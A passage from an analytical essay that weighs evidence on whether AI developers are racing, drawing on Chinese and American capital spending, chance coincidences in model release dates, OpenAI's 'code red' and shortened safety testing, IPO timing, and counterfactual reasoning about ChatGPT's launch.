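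At these invented prices, a five-to-one gap in spending becomes a gap of more than seven to one in computing power. If equipment cost the same in both countries and only buildings were cheaper in China, the gap in computing power would be about four to one.

Rising prices can also make spending grow faster than computing power. If chip prices rose by 25 per cent in a year, a company that spent 60 per cent more on chips would get only 28 per cent more of them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that equipment was expensive in 2026 and would still be in 2027, but that he expected prices to fall sharply by 2028, according to Yicai's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026).

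### Low spending and restricted chips

A Chinese company might spend little on AI because it doesn't care about building the most powerful models, or because it can't buy the chips. Tencent's figures suggest the second explanation. In late 2025 Tencent said that chip shortages were holding back its cloud business, and it spent about 79 billion yuan that year, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. It spent more than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and a company with little interest in AI would be unlikely to increase its spending so quickly.

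The increase came after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. The timing suggests that chip supply had been the constraint, although the Chinese import limits that Brookings describes probably caused some of the shortage. Demand also grew. Tencent's cloud revenue rose 35 per cent, and its AI agent WorkBuddy became the most used AI product in China by volume of text processed, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026).

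Capex can also leave out much of what a company spends on computing power. The Standard reports that Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and investing in it, was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the quarter. It would have been plus 16.9 billion without advance payments for computing power. The difference implies those payments came to 86 billion yuan, more than the company's reported capex.

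Alibaba provided a second test in November 2026, when Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Three days after the rule came out, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the company might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032 and reduce its capital spending somewhat. He attributed this to changes in computing-power policy in various regions, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. A cut in spending would therefore not mean that Alibaba had become less interested in powerful AI.

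Wu also had a reason to blame the rule. His company was spending more cash than it took in, and its shares had fallen about 40 per cent during the year, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. He might have welcomed an excuse to drop an expensive target. JPMorgan analysts expected little direct effect on revenue because they estimated that AI revenue from abroad made up less than 10 per cent of Alibaba's cloud revenue, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba’s AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls*. But revenue from foreign customers is a poor guide to how much Alibaba relied on foreign data centres to train its own models.

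Wu also promised to invest more aggressively in Chinese computing power. Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects most of its additional AI compute after 2027 to come from chips designed by its subsidiary T-Head. Alibaba's total spending might therefore fall much less than its access to advanced chips.

Tencent's executives distinguished between running AI models and training new ones. Ganglani quotes Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, as saying the company could run its models on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Lau said the next version of Tencent's own model would take longer to train. Tencent could keep spending heavily to serve its users while falling further behind the frontier, and no one could tell this from its total capex.

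Low Chinese spending is only weak evidence that China isn't trying to build AGI, because a shortage of chips or money would also keep spending low.

### Four explanations for the American build-out

The American companies have fewer obstacles, so their spending should be better evidence of what they want. But its growth has at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | Spending should rise when | Spending should fall when |
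|---|---|---|
| Racing | A rival pulls ahead or is about to | Rivals slow down, even if customers keep buying |
| Customer demand | Data centres are full and orders grow | Capacity stands idle |
| A common technical advance | Extra compute makes models more useful | Extra compute stops improving them |
| Cheap finance | Investors offer money on easy terms | Money becomes expensive, whatever rivals do |

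There is plenty of evidence of customer demand. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose 48 per cent. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". That demand would give Microsoft a good reason to build more data centres even if it had no competitors.

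But some of the customers may be racing. If OpenAI rents more computing power from Microsoft because it is afraid of Google, Microsoft's accounts will show only a large order. Alibaba says that part of its cloud growth comes from AI laboratories training and running models, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). High cloud revenue is therefore good evidence that cloud companies are responding to customers, but weak evidence that nobody is racing. To separate racing from ordinary demand, we would need to know how much of the revenue comes from AI developers and how much from businesses such as banks and carmakers.

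Demand explains Meta's spending less well, because most of Meta's revenue comes from advertising. Its executives say that its AI model Muse takes a lot of computing power to run and will become profitable once it is more efficient and brings in more revenue. Meta is spending ahead of that revenue, perhaps because it expects customers to come, because it fears that a competitor will reach them first, or both.

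Cheap finance explains less of this investment than it might have a few years ago. In the first nine months of 2026 the four companies invested $496.7 billion, 93 per cent more than a year earlier, and their businesses generated $498 billion in cash. Google and Meta bought back no shares in that time, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks a year earlier, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $500 billion of its market value in a day at the end of October after disappointing results.

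When investors became nervous, Alphabet kept its 2026 spending plan and told them to expect a significant increase in 2027. If easy money were the main reason for the build-out, we would expect companies to plan smaller budgets at such times. Investors are still willing to provide large sums, though, and both Alphabet and Meta have announced plans to raise more. The availability of money probably has more effect on how much the companies can build than on why they want to build.

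A technical advance shared by all the companies is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Companies would buy more chips after such an advance even if they weren't racing. Racing companies would also buy more, because the advance would raise the value of winning.

### Spending too little as the greater risk

Executives often defend their budgets by saying that spending too little would be worse than spending too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than that of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the bigger risk for Meta was building too slowly and missing superintelligence.

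These remarks sound like evidence of racing, but a company without rivals could say the same. Suppose that a company has to build data centres before it knows how much computing power it will need. Let Cₒ be its loss on each unit it builds and doesn't need, and Cᵤ its loss on each unit it needs and hasn't built. A standard result in operations research says that it should keep building until the probability of having enough reaches:

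$$\frac{C_u}{C_u + C_o}$$

If a shortage costs the company as much as a surplus of the same size, it should build enough to meet its needs half the time. If the shortage costs four times as much, it should build enough to meet them 80 per cent of the time. So if its need is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200 units, it should build 150 units in the first case and 180 in the second.

Even without rivalry, a shortage can cost more than a surplus because the company has to turn customers away, whereas it can often use surplus capacity later, as Pichai said. Rivalry adds to the cost of a shortage if a company that falls behind can't catch up. If rivalry were the only reason a shortage cost four times as much as a surplus, it would account for 30 of the 180 units, and the company would build the other 150 without it.

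Zuckerberg's remark fits racing somewhat better than Pichai's, because he was worried about reaching a particular goal too late. But we can't tell from either remark how much less the company would have built without its competitors. Shareholders also put pressure on companies both to spend less and to spend more. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) describes investors as worried both that companies will spend too much and that they will fall behind rivals by spending too little.

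### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 allows a more direct test, because it was a surprise and we know its date. JPMorganChase calls R1 a "forcing event" that revealed a much narrower gap between American and Chinese AI than many had assumed. If American companies were racing China, we might expect them to have raised their spending plans afterwards.

| Company | Plan for 2025 | When the company announced it | Plan by the end of October 2025 |
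|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80bn (AI data centres, year to June) | 3 January | Its financial year had ended |
| Meta | $60–65bn | 24 January | $70–72bn |
| Alphabet | $75bn | 4 February | $91–93bn |
| Amazon | About $100bn | 6 February | About $125bn |

Microsoft published its plan in a January post, seventeen days before R1 came out, so the plan can't have been a response to R1. Chan told Congress that Microsoft had spent approximately $80 billion on AI in 2025, but he was citing that post, which could only describe planned spending. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate the day after R1 came out, but a $500 billion project takes more than a day to negotiate.

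Meta's plan is a less clear case. Zuckerberg announced it four days after the release of R1, but three days before the stock market reacted and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in value. Companies usually prepare their annual budgets over several months, so most of the plan was probably older than R1. Alphabet and Amazon announced theirs two weeks after the release, so they could have made late changes in response.

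The later increases fit the racing explanation. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon together raised their investment plans by about 21 per cent between the start of 2025 and October, using the midpoint of each range. But cloud customers were also asking for more capacity during those months, and American developers were releasing new models of their own.

Spending was also growing quickly before R1. The four companies' capex rose by roughly 60 per cent in 2024, to about $250 billion, and another 60 per cent increase would have brought it to $400 billion in 2025. They spent $257 billion in the first nine months of 2025. If they had merely repeated their third-quarter spending of $113 billion in the fourth quarter, they would have spent $370 billion for the year. These figures come from slightly different measures of capex, but they show no obvious break from the earlier trend. R1 could still have mattered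 if spending would otherwise have slowed.

It isn't even clear whether R1 should have led companies to spend more or less. DeepSeek seemed to have trained a very good model cheaply, and the investors who sold Nvidia's shares concluded that developers would need fewer chips. Others expected cheaper AI to attract so many users that developers would need more. A company could therefore have been reacting to DeepSeek whether it cut its budget or raised it.

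Meta gave its Llama models away, so a better free model from China threatened it more directly than it threatened Amazon, which could rent computing power to people who used DeepSeek's model. If fear of DeepSeek caused the increases, Meta's should have been the largest. Meta raised its planned spending by about 14 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for Alphabet and 25 per cent for Amazon. This is some evidence against the racing explanation, but three companies are a very small sample, and Meta may have responded in other ways, such as by hiring researchers.

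R1 was also a shock to other Chinese companies. In February 2025, about a month after both R1 and Stargate, Alibaba announced a plan to invest 380 billion yuan. It may have been responding to Stargate, which would fit a race between the two countries, or to R1, which came from a much smaller company in its own city that had just overtaken it. We can't tell from the amount and the date which it was, or whether Alibaba had already decided to invest before either one.

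### Data that would make the test stronger

Capital spending lags the decision to invest, because companies commit to spending long before they pay. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had commitments to buy $924 billion of equipment, capacity and other items, and $152 billion of further obligations, mainly leases that had not yet begun. If companies published the date and size of each large commitment, we could check whether they ordered more after a rival's move or had already placed the orders.

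Breaking spending down by purpose would also help. Racing to build a more powerful model should increase spending on training and experiments, while customer demand should mostly increase spending on running existing models. The division is imperfect because the same chips can often do both, and a company might train a better model to please its customers. But if training spending jumped after a rival's release while customers' orders stayed the same, the increase would be hard to explain by demand.

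The best evidence would be budgets from before and after a surprise. If Meta's directors saw a draft before DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 that already included $60–65 billion for that year, R1 did not cause the figure. If the draft included $50 billion and a later version raised it because of DeepSeek, the two drafts would show that Meta reacted and by how much.

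## What release timing shows

Developers keep their draft budgets private, but their model release dates are public. Two releases on the same day may not be moves in a race, though journalists often treat them that way. Dates coincide by chance more often than most people would guess, and a company can bring an announcement forward without building anything faster.

### How often dates coincide by chance

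Suppose that two companies each release ten models a year, on days picked at random from 250 working days. There are 100 ways to pair one company's release with one of the other's, and each pair has 1 chance in 250 of falling on the same day. The expected number of shared dates is:

$$10 \times 10 \times \frac{1}{250} = 0.4$$

If companies ignored each other when choosing release dates, any given pair would still share at least one date in about one year in three. Four companies make six pairs, so together they would average 2.4 shared dates a year. Releases on nearby dates would be much more common.

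| Gap between releases | Expected per year, two companies | Chance of at least one in a year, two companies | Expected per year, four companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.4 | 34% | 2.4 |
| Two working days or fewer | 2.0 | 86% | 12 |
| Five working days or fewer | 4.4 | 99% | 26 |

GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, one week after Anthropic's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). On these assumptions, two companies would produce about four pairs of releases this close together every year by chance.

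Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI evaluation company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic or OpenAI releases something, the bet is that the other will soon follow. If "soon" means within a month, that bet would be right nearly 60 per cent of the time even if the companies chose their release dates at random.

Suppose a company trying to launch on the same day as its rival would manage it at least once in 90 per cent of years. Chance alone produces a shared date in 34 per cent of years, so finding one gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 to 1 in favour of deliberate timing. But if we watch four companies and would count a match between any two, chance produces a match in 92 per cent of years, and the ratio falls to about 1.1 to 1.

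The result depends on what counts as a release. If each company has only three major releases a year, two companies would share a date by chance in about one year in 28, and at least two of four companies would do so in about one year in five. An analyst should therefore decide which releases are major before looking at the dates. On 7 October 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI began rolling out a GPT-6 interface for ChatGPT, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Haiku 5.5 is a cheap model and the other launch was an interface, so the shared date is very little evidence about a race to build more powerful AI.

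Real release dates aren't random. Companies avoid holidays and save announcements for conferences. Several may receive the same new generation of chips within a few months of each other and finish training at about the same time. Those raising money may want something impressive to show investors before a particular date. If these factors leave only 100 plausible release days in the year, the chance that two companies share at least one date rises from about one in three to two in three, even if neither reacts to the other.

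### Moving a launch and building faster

Even when a company deliberately times a release to match a rival's, it may only have moved an announcement. Suppose a company finishes a model every ten weeks and normally waits four weeks before releasing it. If it cuts the wait to two weeks, every release comes two weeks earlier. If it instead learns to finish a model every eight weeks, the first release comes two weeks earlier and the fifth comes ten weeks earlier. Only the second change makes AI advance faster year after year, although an earlier launch could still alarm a rival into speeding up.

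Reports about what researchers were working on are better evidence of the second kind of change. According to the Reuters investigation that Daily Sabah carried, Amodei saw OpenAI's early success with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and moved Anthropic's researchers towards them around late 2024. OpenAI put more resources into its coding product, Codex, after Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code in late 2025. In both cases one company's success changed the other's work, but the reports don't establish that either company went faster overall, since researchers who move to one project leave another.

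### Two launches on 5 February 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) calls them "dueling models". OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* describes OpenAI's announcement as "timed to land at the exact same moment" as Anthropic's. If the two announcements did come at the same moment, chance is a poor explanation, unless both companies usually announce at the same hour.

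Both companies also had a reason to launch that week, because they were about to air competing advertisements during Sunday's Super Bowl. If each had picked a weekday that week at random, there would have been a one-in-five chance of them picking the same day.

OpenAI could have matched Anthropic's release time to the minute only if GPT-5.3-Codex was already finished. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), published the same day, treats the model as the company's first with a "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI must have done the testing behind that classification earlier. The matching release times are therefore, at most, evidence that OpenAI timed its announcement.

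Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that paying ChatGPT users got the model at once, while OpenAI delayed the full access that would let developers automate it at scale. The company may have cared enough about the date to launch before everything was ready. But its own rules require safeguards for a model with this rating, and it could have ignored them if it cared only about the date.

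There is some evidence that OpenAI built GPT-5.3-Codex faster than earlier models, but it doesn't show that competition with Anthropic was the reason. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls it the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". A model that helps its developers write code would speed up their work whether or not they had a rival. Showing that the rivalry changed the schedule would require an earlier plan with a different date.

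### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

OpenAI reportedly brought forward the release of GPT-5.2 after Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), citing a report in The Information, says that Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo on 1 December that he was declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. He promised that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. On 5 December, The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved the release of GPT-5.2 from later in the month to 9 December, according to Sun (2025). OpenAI released it on 11 December.

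OpenAI partly disputed this. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told reporters that the code red helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said the company had been building the model for many months. Kahn (2025) adds in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that selected customers had been testing it for several weeks, so OpenAI had finished it before the memo.

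Both accounts could be mostly true. OpenAI could have spent many months building GPT-5.2 and then moved the launch when Google pulled ahead. If the original date was later in December, the launch moved by at most 20 days. Simo had a reason to play down the change, because business customers might not want a rushed model. The Verge's anonymous sources named a date within two days of the actual launch, so they probably knew something about the schedule.

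The memo is better evidence of a reaction than the release date is. Altman delayed OpenAI's advertising plans and its work on AI agents to put more people and computing power into ChatGPT, and he gave competition from Google as a reason. Putting off advertising was costly for a company that was spending its cash quickly. This is good evidence that Google was driving OpenAI's decisions that month.

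It is weaker evidence that Google made OpenAI develop more powerful AI sooner. The code red moved resources to some projects from others, including AI agents, which many developers consider central to more powerful AI. ChatGPT may have improved faster while work on agents slowed.

### The first days of September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If two companies each made ten releases a year, about two pairs a year would fall this close together by chance. These releases were bigger than most, which makes the timing somewhat more surprising, but the dates alone are still weak evidence of racing.

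Two days is also too short to develop a frontier model, so neither company can have built its model in response to the other's launch. But one of them could have moved its launch because it expected the other's. Showing this would require evidence like The Verge's reporting on GPT-5.2, which gave a planned date and a reason for changing it.

### Shortened safety testing

A company in a hurry can also save time by testing less. On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to assess the safety of its latest models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report cited eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". Other outlets repeated the story, all relying on the *Financial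 Times* report.

OpenAI might have needed less time for testing because it had automated tests that people used to do by hand, or because its newest model, o3, differed too little from earlier ones to need six months. However, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that people involved said testing had become less thorough and lacked resources, which better tools wouldn't explain.

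The same sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. That motive makes the report evidence of racing, because a company without rivals might also cut testing to earn money sooner. Testers would know how many days they had, but might know less about why executives chose the launch date. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* connects the report to an earlier complaint by Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, that safety had taken a back seat to products. His complaint supports the claim that OpenAI neglected safety, but not that competitors were the cause.

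When Simo launched GPT-5.2 that December, she said that OpenAI only releases models when it is confident that its safety protocols "have been followed". Her statement doesn't contradict the *Financial Times* report, since a company can shorten a protocol and then follow it. Anthropic has been more open about competition. Murgia recounts that in 2026 it cited pressure from competitors when it weakened a pledge to withhold models it could not guarantee were safe. That is direct evidence of the company's stated reason, although blaming competitors is also a convenient way to justify weakening a burdensome promise.

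Cutting testing from six months to one week would bring a release forward by nearly six months, far more than any change OpenAI might have made to GPT-5.2's launch. Later models would also come out nearly six months sooner, but the gain wouldn't grow with each release, and developers wouldn't necessarily finish models any faster.

Comparing testing times across many models would help show whether testing has become shorter because companies are racing or because their tools have improved. If companies test for less time when a rival is about to launch, and for longer when no launch is near, racing would be the better explanation. If testing time falls steadily whatever rivals do, automation or a general impatience to sell would fit better.

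### Stock-market filings as a rival explanation

Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which could have made them hurry even without a technical rival. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document companies must file with American regulators before such a sale. OpenAI confirmed its submission on 8 June.

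Neither company could have prepared an IPO filing in the week between the announcements, so OpenAI must have started before Anthropic announced, even though the timing looks like a reaction. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) described both companies as already preparing on 3 December 2025, two days after Altman's code red memo. OpenAI could still have filed or announced sooner because Anthropic had. In a statement quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI confidentially files for IPO*, OpenAI said it announced the filing because it expected the news to leak.

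Reuters also found evidence of haste. Altman clashed with his chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could meet the listing requirements so quickly, and reportedly told her to figure it out or hire different bankers and lawyers. Each company wanted to list first, partly because the first listing could influence how investors value the other company. They were racing to sell shares, which doesn't by itself make anyone build more powerful AI sooner.

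A planned share sale could affect when a company releases models, because the company would want strong products and growing revenue before investors set a price. If this explains why companies rush releases, releases should cluster before dates that matter to investors, and the pressure to release should ease when a sale is postponed.

By the end of June 2026, OpenAI was leaning towards delaying its stock market listing until 2027, mainly because Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. In August, Friar told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, though she left open an earlier date. In September, Altman ruled out 2026, citing safety (Ma 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra that month. The launch is only weak evidence against the stock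 market as the main reason for OpenAI's speed, because the model was probably well advanced by June and OpenAI still had to impress investors eventually.

Anthropic kept to its timetable. American rules require a company to publish its registration statement at least 15 days before it starts formally marketing shares (International Business Times, *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*). Anthropic published its statement on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. It had released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, as we would expect if it wanted new products to show investors. But a company that releases models this often will usually have released one shortly before any date we choose.

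The sale could also affect how fast Anthropic builds later models. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It already held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover the first year's payments without the sale. The later commitments are much harder to meet without new money or rapidly growing revenue.

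On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make models safe and said that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Making the promise that day didn't require Anthropic to give anything up. The company's voting rules are stronger evidence for the promise. The co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, so outside shareholders can't force Anthropic to hurry. But they can still sell their shares, and the co-founders, who can't sell theirs for up to a year, have a personal interest in the price.

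The end of these restrictions allows another test. Most other existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell, until about the middle of May 2027. If Anthropic brings launches forward to just before that date while its rivals are quiet, the stock market will explain the timing better than racing does.

### Finished models and public dates

The time between finishing a model and releasing it varies so much that public dates may not show which company was ahead. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and selected customers had GPT-5.2 for several weeks before its release. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 but launched it only in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT, so release dates suggest it was following OpenAI even though it had a working chatbot first.

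Suppose one company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, while another finishes a similar model in May and releases it in June. The first company seems to be catching up, although it finished four months earlier.

Companies can also use a model before they release it. OpenAI's developers used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to help build the finished one, so the model was affecting the pace of development before its launch. A company could speed up its development a great deal this way without releasing anything.

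A few dates for each major model would make these comparisons much more reliable.

| Date to disclose | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Start and end of training | Whether the work began before the rival's move |
| First use inside the company | When the model could begin to speed up other work |
| Start and end of safety testing | Whether testing became shorter when a rival was about to launch |
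| Planned release date, and every later change | Whether the company moved the launch, by how much and when |

The planned date would be the most useful, but only if the company recorded it before it knew what its rival would do. Companies would resist publishing their plans in advance, but they could give them to an outside evaluator and publish them six months after the launch, with the reason for each change. Amodei and Altman both promised in September 2026 to admit independent evaluators with "employee-like access", who would be well placed to check the dates. A company that wanted to look unhurried could still write down an earlier launch date than it expected, so the evaluators would need to compare the official plan with the one its engineers were using.

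## What would have happened without a given actor

Saying that OpenAI drives the AI race implies that the other companies would be moving more slowly if OpenAI had held back. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Anyone who names a driver of the race needs to work out what would have happened without it. A release plan written before a rival's move would show roughly what a company would have done without that move.

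Levy (2015) argues in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* that nearly all causal claims imply a counterfactual. Political scientists who study only a few cases depend on counterfactuals. Fearon (1991) observed in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that they routinely test a supposed cause by discussing an imagined case in which it was absent. The danger is that people imagine whatever suits them, and the historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as "parlour games".

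### Standards for judging a counterfactual

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for counterfactuals in 1996. Levy revised them, and Lebow's *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) offered a partly different list of eight. The three versions share most of their practical advice.

A good counterfactual changes as little of the real past as possible. The claim that the First World War would not have happened without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand meets this standard, because the plot could easily have failed. Levy contrasts it with the claim that a democratic Soviet Union would have meant no Cold War. Making the Soviet Union democratic would have required so many other changes that nobody could trace the result to democracy. In AI, imagining that nobody founded OpenAI changes far more of the past than imagining that a rumour never reached Sam Altman.

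What would have happened also depends on why things went differently. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, asks what he would have eaten one morning if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. He would have eaten bread if his children had finished the oatmeal, but if he hadn't gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. Similarly, if OpenAI had delayed ChatGPT because it was short of chips, a rival with enough chips could have gone ahead, but if the reason was that chatbots invented too many facts, its rivals might well have waited too.

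A counterfactual changes one fact and infers what would have followed, and the assumptions behind that inference must be compatible with the change. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that without railways, the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century, partly because people would have invented cars sooner. Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars would have been able to build railways. Google hurried out its chatbot Bard, launched in March 2023, because of ChatGPT, so people make a similar mistake if they cite Bard to show that Google would have acted without ChatGPT.

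Lebow warns that changing one event usually changes others. If Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, he might have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But he would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Fidel Castro, the Soviets would have had no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

Later events can also bring history back to its original course. Some people think the United States escalated the Vietnam War because of a Vietcong attack on its base at Pleiku in 1965. But McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would come along soon. People may also act because they foresee the alternative future. Lebow thinks that if the archduke had survived, growing Russian power would have forced Germany into a defensive strategy by 1917, making war much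 less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have seen this coming and had more reason to fight sooner. Similarly, an AI developer that waits may tempt a rival to move first.

A claim about what would have happened is unreliable if it depends on a long chain of events, even when each event is plausible. Lebow puts the chance of five events all happening, each with even odds, at about 3 per cent. The claim that without ChatGPT there would be no AI race in 2026 depends on many events, but the claim that Google would have launched Bard later depends on only one or two.

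Finally, a counterfactual should have checkable consequences. Levy's model example is Frank Harvey's study of whether Al Gore would have invaded Iraq if he had won the 2000 election. Harvey examined the beliefs of Gore and his likely advisers, public opinion, and American intelligence failures, and concluded that Gore probably would have invaded. Few people had thought the beliefs of Gore's advisers were relevant to an argument about George W. Bush. Similarly, the best evidence about how much OpenAI mattered may be in Google's and Anthropic's files.

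Lebow accepts that these standards are better at eliminating bad counterfactuals than at proving good ones. Hindsight is also a problem. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis had become inevitable, and when every more violent outcome had become impossible. The answer to one question should settle the other, but the experts saw more room for chance when they considered the violent outcomes. Someone sure that a chatbot boom was inevitable by late 2022 could also ask when it became impossible for all companies to keep waiting.

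### Replaceability

An actor is replaceable to the extent that others would have done the same thing at about the same time. Judging this requires asking whether anyone else would have acted and, if so, how much later. People who say that a technology "would have happened anyway" usually answer only the first question. But even if an identical product was certain to follow, the first company's launch mattered far more if that product would have taken another two years than if it would have taken another week.

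We can combine the two answers. Let p be the probability that somebody else would have acted within H months, and d the average delay if they did. If we count the delay as H months when nobody does, then:

$$\text{expected delay} = p\,d + (1-p)\,H$$

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival would have acted within three years, with an average delay of three months. If the delay is counted as 36 months when no rival would have acted in that time, the expected delay is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 36, or 6.3 months. More than half of this comes from the 10 per cent chance that no rival would have acted. An actor who was very probably replaceable can therefore have made a large expected difference. The result depends on the time horizon H, here three years, which the analyst has to choose, so the calculation is most useful for showing which assumption matters most.

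### The release of ChatGPT

Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Anthropic had about 50 people when it finished training Claude in the summer of 2022. Its staff were in awe of the model, but Amodei worried about the consequences of releasing it and chose to keep testing it internally. The Reuters investigation that Daily Sabah carried dates the training to early 2022. By either date, Anthropic had Claude at least about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

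Amodei explained the decision on a podcast in February 2026. He said Anthropic had worried that releasing Claude would start an "arms race", and he called the choice "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). NDTV reports that he also thought a release could have pressured other companies to launch models without proper safety checks. He gave this explanation more than three years later, and it makes his company look good. But Anthropic did give up the chance to be first, which is more consistent with his account than with an interest only in growth.

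OpenAI heard about the chatbot anyway. Four unnamed people told Reuters that rumours of it spurred Altman to act in mid-November 2022, and that he ordered staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One of them recalled the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks". Some employees were already developing a "super-assistant", and the co-founder John Schulman was reportedly working on a separate chat interface. OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

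ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its dominance of internet search, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI's Sam Altman declares 'code red' to improve ChatGPT*, which cites *The New York Times*. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* adds that Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI and that China's technology giants rushed to build chatbots. An article on the AI Now Institute's website says only that ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment".

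Reuters published its account in June 2026, but parts of the story appeared earlier. According to Tech Policy Press, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel interviewed ten current and former employees for their November 2023 *Atlantic* article about OpenAI. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* quotes an article from the third anniversary of the launch, which says that Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market and to see how ordinary people would use the company's AI. Some employees were nervous that the product was unfinished. These accounts may share sources, so we shouldn't treat them as independent confirmation.

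Reuters doesn't report a denial. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives, and Schulman didn't respond. This is weak evidence either way, because companies often decline to comment on both true and false stories. The order is more informative, if the witnesses remember it correctly. Fear of a competitor would explain the two-week deadline, since a company that only wanted to see how people used a chatbot could have learned just as much by launching in January.

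### Four candidates for driver

OpenAI most likely set off the reaction at Google, which declared its emergency after ChatGPT's public launch, not while Anthropic had Claude but had not released it. But Google launched Bard less than four months after ChatGPT, so it must already have had much of the technology. ChatGPT clearly made Google release a chatbot sooner, but how much it sped up Google's work on better models is less clear, although the investment that followed probably sped up development across the industry.

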